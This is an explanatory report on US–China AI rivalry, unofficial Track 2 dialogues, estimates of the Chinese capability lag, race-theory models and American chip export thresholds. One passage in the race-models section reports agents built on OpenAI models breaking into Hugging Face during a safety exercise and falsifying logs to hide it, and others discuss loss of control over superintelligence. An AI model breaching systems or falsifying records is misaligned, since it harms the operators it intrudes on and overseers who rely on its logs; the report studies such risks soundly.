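# US–China competition over AI and the unofficial diplomacy meant to reduce its dangers

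## The rivalry and the three kinds of diplomacy

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. Since 2022 the American government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese government has answered with restrictions of its own. Scientists, scholars, company staff and retired officials from the two countries have kept meeting. They have no authority to negotiate, but they look for dangers that both governments might agree to limit, such as a terrorist group getting hold of a powerful model, or an accident in one country that the other mistakes for an attack. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 diplomacy, and the debate over whether they change anything is much older than the meetings about AI.

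### What the two countries compete for

The competition is most visible in frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in the United States, and Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba try to match them. Training such a model takes compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Many of the best chips come from the American company Nvidia, so the United States can hinder Chinese model development through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of a product or technology to foreign buyers or require a licence for it. A developer short of compute can use less of it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. Zhang (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney before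 the presidents met that May, thought that bargaining over chips, models, supply chains and technical standards might matter more than the familiar disputes over Taiwan and tariffs.

The military side is harder to see from outside. Chips that train chatbots can also train systems that find targets in satellite pictures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* explained that the American case for the controls rests on the fear that advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces. People on the Chinese side also worry about some military uses. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, veterans of unofficial talks discussed the risks of putting AI into early-warning and command systems.

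The United States and China also compete for foreign customers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the United States to "export its full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to countries that join its side. Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, a commentary on Southeast Asia's position, points out that many parts of this stack come from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China itself. Beijing published its own plan three days after Washington's. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* contrasts its language of collaboration with the American language of dominance, but the Chinese government also wants foreign customers. Chinese companies win many of them with open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone can run and alter them. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates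 China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai expect that developers who build on these cheap or free models may also adopt Chinese software tools and cloud services.

### Who decides

Private investment drives AI development in the United States and state planning drives it in China, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). In both countries, though, one man makes the major decisions about AI and about relations with the other country.

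President Donald Trump has overruled or delayed his own departments. He put off tougher chip limits before a trip to China in November 2026, according to American press reports collected in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, writes and enforces the export controls. The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, leads the talks with China on AI and much of the trade negotiation. The Fudan researchers trace the Treasury's role partly to a change of staff in March 2026, when David Sacks, who had run AI policy from the White House, moved to an advisory post. Bessent has also pressed for tighter controls, complaining in November that Commerce was too slow in restricting certain Nvidia chips. Congress can hold hearings and investigate. Yun Sun of the Stimson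 Center, a research institute in Washington, told VOA in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that this could complicate policy but that Trump's preferences would remain influential.

In Beijing, the Communist Party leadership under President Xi Jinping sets policy and the ministries carry it out. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, deals with the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and Vice Premier He Lifeng deals with Bessent on trade. The commerce ministry handles retaliation. Both it and the foreign ministry objected to the latest American chip rule, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Party-run newspaper Global Times. Outsiders seldom learn what the ministries say to each other, which is one reason foreigners value conversations with Chinese scholars who advise those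 ministries.

The companies own most of what the governments bargain over. In May 2026 Bessent disclosed that American officials were consulting Google and OpenAI on when to release their next models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was present when the presidents met in Beijing and again in Washington. An American licence to sell chips has no effect unless Chinese companies buy them, and Beijing has a say in whether they do.

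### From October 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on advanced chips for China. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open official talks on AI, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and no second round followed. On 30 October 2025, in South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in which China suspended its new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers everywhere need, and the United States suspended an extension of its technology controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, which drew on the Financial Times. Trump visited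 Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to restart the official AI talks. Xi came to Washington in September, when the two agreed, at least in principle, on an incident channel for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack. They also extended the truce to 10 January 2027. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. Their fourth meeting of the year should take place at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

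### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Track 1 means official talks between governments, such as the Geneva round of 2024 and the dialogue that Bessent leads. He calls the subject of his dialogue "super intelligence", or SI. The Trump administration has used this name for advanced AI in general since 2026, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes it as the administration's preferred term. Other writers reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability.

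Track 2 means unofficial talks between people who hold no government office, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. Track 1.5 talks include both non-officials and serving officials, who usually take part in a private capacity.

The psychiatrist William Davidson and the diplomat Joseph Montville brought the term into print during the Cold War. *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981) argued that Americans and Russians could usefully discuss strategic arms and much else outside official channels. Their definition, which Montville quoted 25 years later in *Track Two Diplomacy*, mostly described a frame of mind. It referred to "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that was open-minded and optimistic, based on the assumption that adversaries will respond to goodwill. By 1987 Montville had a more practical definition, in which unofficial participants help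 leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without bargaining for advantage. He added that unofficial diplomacy could not replace official relations.

Peter Jones, a former negotiator who became a professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote the standard scholarly account, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). The publisher's summary describes informal dialogues among academics, religious leaders, retired officials and others that bring new ideas and relationships to official diplomacy. Jones regrets the word "diplomacy" because the participants represent no state and should not try to. He also warns in a Global Brief article, *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), that people use the label "track two" for quite different things. Some dialogues bring together people close to power to manage a conflict, while others gather civil society groups that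 want to change who holds power. The American and Chinese meetings on AI are of the first kind, and their organisers hope to be heard in ministries.

The line between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurred in practice. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has helped fund several US–China dialogues, interviewed organisers and participants for *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. They said that both sides tend to brief their governments afterwards even when no official attended, and that everyone understands this. One American official who joined talks on AI and biological risks was happy about the Chinese note-takers: "it's faster if they write a report and send it directly through their intelligence".

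### How ideas travel from unofficial talks to governments

If an American diplomat asks whether Beijing might accept a ban on AI tools that attack nuclear command networks, he has made an offer, or will appear to have made one. A retired general can ask the same question over dinner without committing anybody, and the government can disown him if the answer is no or the newspapers find out. In his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, recalled that he more than once had the State Department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some private initiative. He feared that foreigners would mistake a private view for an American position. After leaving office he took part in such talks himself, and came to value them as a way of exploring ideas "without committing anyone to anything".

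Deniability mattered most where contact was forbidden. The earliest talks between influential Israelis and Palestinians, for example, took place when Israeli law barred citizens from meeting members of the Palestine Liberation Organization. American and Chinese officials can telephone each other, so the argument for deniable contact between their countries is limited to subjects that officials avoid and periods such as 2025, when the official AI talks had lapsed.

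People in a dialogue have to find out whether they mean the same thing by the terms they use. "Autonomy" in a weapon may mean that it steers itself or that it chooses whom to kill. Founders Pledge credits the dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University with a common understanding of such terms, which it thinks may influence the official talks. (Founders Pledge gave or advised on a $100,000 grant for a Brookings dialogue on AI, so it is judging work that it supports.) Once participants share a vocabulary, they can draft proposals that officials would recognise. They may propose a red line, which is a capability or use of AI that the parties say must not be developed or allowed. They may also propose a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification or hotline that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces. Anything more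 binding raises the question of verification, which is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

Participants also exchange information, which is a central part of Founders Pledge's theory. Each state arms because it cannot tell whether the other's preparations are defensive, and each takes the other's arming as proof of bad intent. Scholars call this the security dilemma. The report gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. After President Richard Nixon renounced such weapons, Soviet officials apparently thought the continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland was a cover, and they went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Contact between scientists might have helped, but the account relies on the testimony of defectors, and Soviet leaders determined to see a trick could have suspected friendly scientists too. The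 problem is harder with AI, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the software inside can do.

Many organisers go further and say that contact builds trust. They cite a theory from social psychology that was first tested on racial prejudice, for instance between students who shared rooms. A 2006 review of many studies found less prejudice where there was more contact. The average correlation was –0.215, which means that contact accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge sensibly chooses not to rely on this research. Two governments' interests can conflict without any prejudice, and nobody knows how changing someone's mind at a conference leads to a change in national policy.

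The effect of unofficial talks depends in the end on who takes part and whom they report to at home. Scholars call this passage to the official side "transfer", the subject of Carson's (2012) *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*. It happens through briefings and written summaries, and when a participant later takes a government post. Organisers therefore recruit retired senior officials, who know how a ministry works and can get a hearing there. Jones sees a drawback in this, which practitioners call the autonomy dilemma: participants with good access tend to think as their governments do, while independent thinkers often have nobody in office who will listen. Founders Pledge's interviewees reported that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them.

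Even a well-connected participant needs luck with timing, because officials take up outside ideas mostly in the rare periods when they are looking for some. *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye 2007), a RAND Corporation study, found unofficial security dialogues somewhat more effective in South Asia than in the Middle East, where stalled official peace talks held back the unofficial ones too. Jones answers the charge that early dialogues are wasted effort by arguing that they produce the people and proposals that make officials willing to move. Both may be right, but Jones's point is hard to refute, because supporters of a dialogue with no results can always say it is still early.

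### The usual working rules

Most dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it. Without it, a Chinese professor or a former American general would have to speak as if the newspapers might quote them. Organisers also like neutral ground, so that neither delegation seems to have come to the other's capital to ask for favours. In 2011 Shultz sponsored a meeting at Stanford University at which retired Indians and Pakistanis, some of whom had only recently left very senior posts, discussed their countries' nuclear weapons. He found the talk "tough, even brutal at times", and productive.

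Membership should stay stable, because people who expect to meet again have a reason to be honest and can notice when someone's position has changed. Jones insists on a continuing series of meetings rather than single workshops, and Founders Pledge suggests multi-year grants for the same reason. It also defends good hotels and business-class flights, arguing that influential people may not come without them. Several of its interviewees recommended alcohol as well.

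An impartial outsider, called the "third party", often convenes and moderates the dialogues. US–China dialogues frequently have one host from each country instead, as at Brookings and Tsinghua. Whoever convenes a dialogue has to be open about who pays for it. Foundations and a few governments have traditionally paid for Track 2, and Jones thinks a convener should refuse money that comes with conditions.

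### Testing a claim of influence

These rules make for candid talk and poor evidence. An organiser can take credit for an official agreement while the conversation behind the claim stays private. Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, treats evaluation as one of the field's particularly difficult problems. Three tests help to sort the claims that a dialogue changed policy:

1. The idea came first. Participants set it down in a dated document before officials adopted it. This excludes dialogues that repeated settled policy. It does not exclude an official who gave a participant the idea to try out on the other side, a real possibility when participants come from institutes close to the state.

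2. The official text resembles the idea in its particulars. Two documents that both favour "safe AI" prove nothing, since people who work on the same problem often reach the same obvious answers. An unusual phrase or an identical definition is worth much more.

3. Officials testify to the link. The best witness helped to write the official text and has nothing to gain from the story. Organisers and funders have reputations to look after. Officials may prefer not to admit a debt to outsiders, so their silence is weak evidence against a claim.

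Jones's favourite case shows how hard it is to pass all three. Iran reached a nuclear agreement with six powers in 2015, after years of quiet unofficial meetings between Iranians and Westerners, so the order of events fits. Jones wrote in Global Brief that people who knew the meetings recognised some of the ideas in the deal. Outsiders have no text from the meetings to compare with it. Some of the negotiators had earlier attended the unofficial talks, but he neither names nor quotes any of them. He concludes that Track 2 probably did not cause the agreement but "most certainly" helped to set the stage. His evidence supports the first claim better than it supports the certainty of the second.

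Some effects leave no text, so the tests will miss them. For example, a diplomat in a crisis may know whom to call because the two once attended the same conference. Founders Pledge counts such backchannels, and the training of experts whom governments later hire, among the main benefits of these dialogues. Confirming such an effect requires other evidence, such as who was called and when.

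## How close the two countries are, and when rivals have reason to race

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly three to eight months behind the American frontier. The size of the lead matters because it limits how long the leading country can pause without being overtaken. A government whose companies were a year ahead could let them stop for some months to test a worrying model, but one whose companies were only a few weeks ahead would fear losing first place if they paused.

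### The measured gap

The most direct comparison of the two countries comes from the American government. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty determines the chance that the model solves the task. It estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so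 GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high.

DeepSeek's own tests put the model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or because the questions leak into their training data, but this is harder with private ones. CAISI's results call for some caution because it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

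The British government's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking and found a smaller gap. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. It declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that closed American models had made in April 2026.

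So far they don't seem to have matched it quickly. The Decoder reported that the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. In October, *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

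General indexes, which combine many tests, give shorter lags. Epoch AI calculated in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb (2026), used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. The same page shows that Anthropic's best model had by then reached 60. The lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to gain the remaining nine points. If progress at the frontier speeds up, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

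The open-weight lag is also an imperfect measure of China's lag. It can make China look further behind than it is if a Chinese company keeps its strongest model closed. The figure would also shrink without any Chinese progress if an American company published a strong open-weight model. In 2026 the error was probably small, because Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models. CAISI avoids this problem by comparing countries, but it too can count only released models.

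American companies also have better access to advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. More chips allow a developer to run more experiments and serve more users. A country that could run ten times as many copies of an equally able model would still have an advantage. Chinese developers have the advantage in the prices that users pay. At advertised prices, the British institute's simulated attack cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests, although an earlier CAISI evaluation had put DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. These prices don't show what the companies spent on development. A follower can often spend less than a leader because it can use published research and distillation.

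In remarks reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He said this complicates any talks about cooperation.

### Two games

Whether closeness leads to a race depends on what each government expects to gain. Suppose each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint and racing to build the most capable AI. The table gives one government's score for each outcome, and the other government is scored the same way.

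| Own choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning alone is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning alone is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If winning alone is safe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint earns 3*p* points on average and racing earns 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 3*p* + 1. Racing is one point better whatever the other side does, so both governments race and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

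Now suppose that an accident with the new AI would hurt the country that built it. If a lone winner usually gets 4, but one time in ten suffers a disaster worth −16, the average is 2. Racing then earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, and restraint is at least as good once *p* reaches one half. If a government thinks the other side is 60 per cent likely to hold back, it can expect 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing. At 40 per cent it can expect 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races, although it would prefer that neither side did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma.

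In the prisoner's dilemma, assurances about intentions are useless even when they are sincere. An American president who knew for certain that China would hold back would still race, because racing alone pays 4. Talks can still help if they change what the governments believe about the payoffs. If scientists persuade both capitals that a lone winner runs a serious risk of disaster, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Scientists have some evidence to show them. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Experts disagree about how much worse things could get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI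 researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

In the trust dilemma, talk about intentions can matter too, because a rise in *p* from 40 to 60 per cent is enough to reverse the decision. But a government that has decided to race has a motive to sound peaceful, since it gets 2 if the other side shows restraint and only 1 if it doesn't. A listener should therefore discount friendly words that a racing government could say just as easily. Even imperfect verification is more informative. Suppose one side thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is showing restraint, and its inspections would catch a secret racer seven times in ten and never accuse an innocent country. If the inspections find nothing, the probability of restraint rises to 69 per cent (0.4 divided by 0.58), well over the threshold.

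Verification alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each government still does better by racing, whatever it sees the other do. Verification helps if the game repeats and each side answers a breach by racing from then on. A government that cheats then gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, when restraint would have given it 3 each time. Restraint is worthwhile if governments value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But an AI race with a decisive winner may have no next round. Slow or unreliable detection is also a problem. In the economic model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop, and when they cannot monitor each other well they fall into a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to give up first.

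### What the race models add

The two games treat racing as a single choice, but in practice a developer decides how much safety work to do. The best-known model of that decision is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Oxford, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. According to the abstract, the danger increases with more teams and more enmity between them, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger.

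A case with two countries shows why. Safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that the winner's technology works without disaster, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Enmity also runs from 0 to 1. At 0.9, a rival's safe victory is worth only a tenth of one's own, so the laggard is willing to cut safety to a tenth of the leader's level to win. The leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If both countries know how capable the other is, the leader in equilibrium chooses safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 results in safety of 0.5 and an even chance of disaster. A lead of 0.09 results in safety of 0.1 and a nine in ten chance of disaster. Two countries that discover they are nearly level will therefore behave far more dangerously than two that discover a wide gap.

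The model assumes that the better performer always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of victory, and at 50 it gives 99 per cent. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners does little to improve the chance of winning, so both sides are more careful. Openness about capabilities then reduces the danger on balance, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less. The earlier warning about information holds only in highly decisive races. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, openness changes from the safer condition to the riskier one when decisiveness passes about 6.

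Nobody knows what the figure is for AI, and the paper's historical cases provide only limited evidence. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned of the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that wrong beliefs about a rival can cause a build-up. It is weaker evidence for the model, which concerns accidents with a dangerous new technology, because the missile race was largely about numbers. The paper itself distinguishes these two sorts of race. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the paper's results, so they cannot count as a test of them.

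In unofficial talks, rivals can share reports of accidents and methods for preventing them without revealing who is ahead. Detailed comparisons of capability are riskier to share when both sides think a small lead would be decisive, though public test results have already disclosed much of this information.

A laggard may also behave worse than these calculations suggest. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Widening the American lead could therefore calm the race only if relations were fairly good.

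There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data, they found that players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so, with odds about 80 per cent higher in the fullest analysis.

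The finding in the title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, the one who was ahead played more safely than the one who was behind, but the difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). The game also differed from an AI race because a risk could hurt only the player who took it, while an AI disaster would harm the rival too. The experiment is best read as tentative evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness.

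Katzke and Futerman also conclude that racing is a mistake, but they accept the racers' premise that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that such an advantage would give a nuclear-armed rival reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Progress fast enough to outpace every other army and AI system would probably also be too fast for the builders to keep control. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, since a rival could keep pace if the project leaked and would have reason to attack if it didn't.

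Katzke and Futerman score the outcomes at 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint while the other races. By the same calculation as before, restraint is the better choice if the other side is at least one-ninth likely to restrain, so they think imperfect verification would be enough. The threshold is low largely because they score being the only side to show restraint at 0. Many officials would say that being at the mercy of a superintelligent rival is much worse than a race, and scoring it at −10 raises the threshold to 58 per cent. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a race may end just as badly. Their own example shows how finely balanced the choice can be. An American government that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent risk that China will build it otherwise, will build it if it regards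 the two disasters as equally bad.

The argument also depends on being able to recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because civilian and military uses look nearly alike, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out by the size of its data centres. Size is a less reliable sign when companies also build enormous data centres to train and run commercial models. Work on superintelligence may also start from the most capable commercial model of the previous year.

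### Whether China is racing

All these models assume that both racers have the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, denies that this describes the United States and China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

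People making that claim can cite plenty of American examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in favour of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

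China's official policy emphasizes spreading AI through the economy, in factories, hospitals and public services. A government with that aim wants models that are good, cheap and widely used, and gains little from reaching superintelligence a few months before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can profit from a technology by adopting it well, without leading its development. Rendall and colleagues add that the two countries have not imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights fits this reading, since a state that expected its best model to deliver world dominance would be unlikely to let companies give it away.

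Those who think the race is real can answer that China's aims matter less than its abilities. Its models are months behind America's, its armed forces can use the same chips and software, and a government can change its goal faster than a rival can rebuild a lost lead. A policy aimed at factories also pays for engineers, data centres and power supply that would serve a superintelligence project equally well. China's silence about such a project is weak evidence that none exists, because a state that had one would have reason not to announce it.

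Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The measured gap shows that Chinese companies compete hard with American ones to make capable models, but not that the Chinese leadership wants superintelligence or believes it would bring dominance. The case for an all-out American race depends on something like that belief. The American government doesn't consistently act as if superintelligence would bring dominance either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be an odd concession if the two countries were in a contest for survival.

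They also warn that the story could be self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders who conclude that the United States is racing for decisive superiority may feel forced to follow, whatever they wanted before. In the trust dilemma, this would be a fall in *p* on the Chinese side. This is one of the few places where a well-connected Chinese scholar who has heard the American debate firsthand could make a difference, by reporting how much of it is policy and how much is salesmanship.

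### The argument over slowing down in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, revived the idea of restraint on 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

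President Trump rejected this. Rendall and colleagues cite New York Times coverage of his view that reining in AI requires only a smart president. They also quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. His position makes sense if winning alone is worth 4. In that case, he and Amodei disagree mostly about the danger to the winner, and a larger or smaller Chinese threat would not settle their disagreement.

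Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an older argument for getting both speed and safety. In 2024 he recommended that the United States race to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it on safety work. The Oxford model supports his reasoning, since a leader that is further ahead in the model chooses more safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would let this happen without starting a war, and that it needs an American government that cares about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little sign of caring. The measured gap is also a problem for the plan. If the American lead is eight months, a three-month pause would leave five, but if the lead is nearer four months, as the general indexes suggest, the same pause would use up most of it.

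This is why Amodei's third step matters so much to the other two, and why it is the hardest. Even after the Washington summit later that September, experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. For Beijing, a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead. Amodei is also an awkward person to propose slowing down, because in a 2024 essay quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". A Chinese official who remembers that essay may suspect that the call to slow down serves the same purpose, and he would not believe otherwise unless an American offer required the United States to give something up.

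## American controls on advanced chips

The obvious concession for the United States to offer is to give up part of its control over advanced chips. Chinese companies want the chips, Chinese factories cannot yet make equally good ones in large numbers, and the American government decides which chips Nvidia and its competitors may sell to China. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, loosened them three times between May 2025 and January 2026, and tightened them again in November 2026.

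The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. Its first broad set, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), justified the controls on military grounds, saying that China had put "vast resources" into modernising its armed forces, partly by drawing on civilian technology. A revision a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explained that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

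### How the rules measure a chip

Manufacturers quote several speeds for the same chip, because a chip works faster, though less accurately, when it stores each number in fewer bits. The bureau's measure, total processing performance (TPP), allows for this by multiplying the speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

If a chip can process numbers of several bit lengths, the highest result counts as its total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The 2022 rule set the threshold at 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100.

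That rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023), an engineer's notes on Nvidia's products, lists both limits and the two chips Nvidia made to fit them, the A800 and the H800. These calculated as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips. Slow links delay training, in which thousands of chips constantly share results, but good engineers can work around much of the delay.

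In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of links and added one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that carries its circuits). A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Two lower bands, with a lighter procedure for some sales, cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

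The density test stops a manufacturer from evading the licence requirement by cutting a chip into pieces that the buyer could wire together again. A quarter of Nvidia's H200 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold, but it would still need a licence because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, 19.4.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Under the 2023 thresholds |
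|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Above |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below |
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Above |

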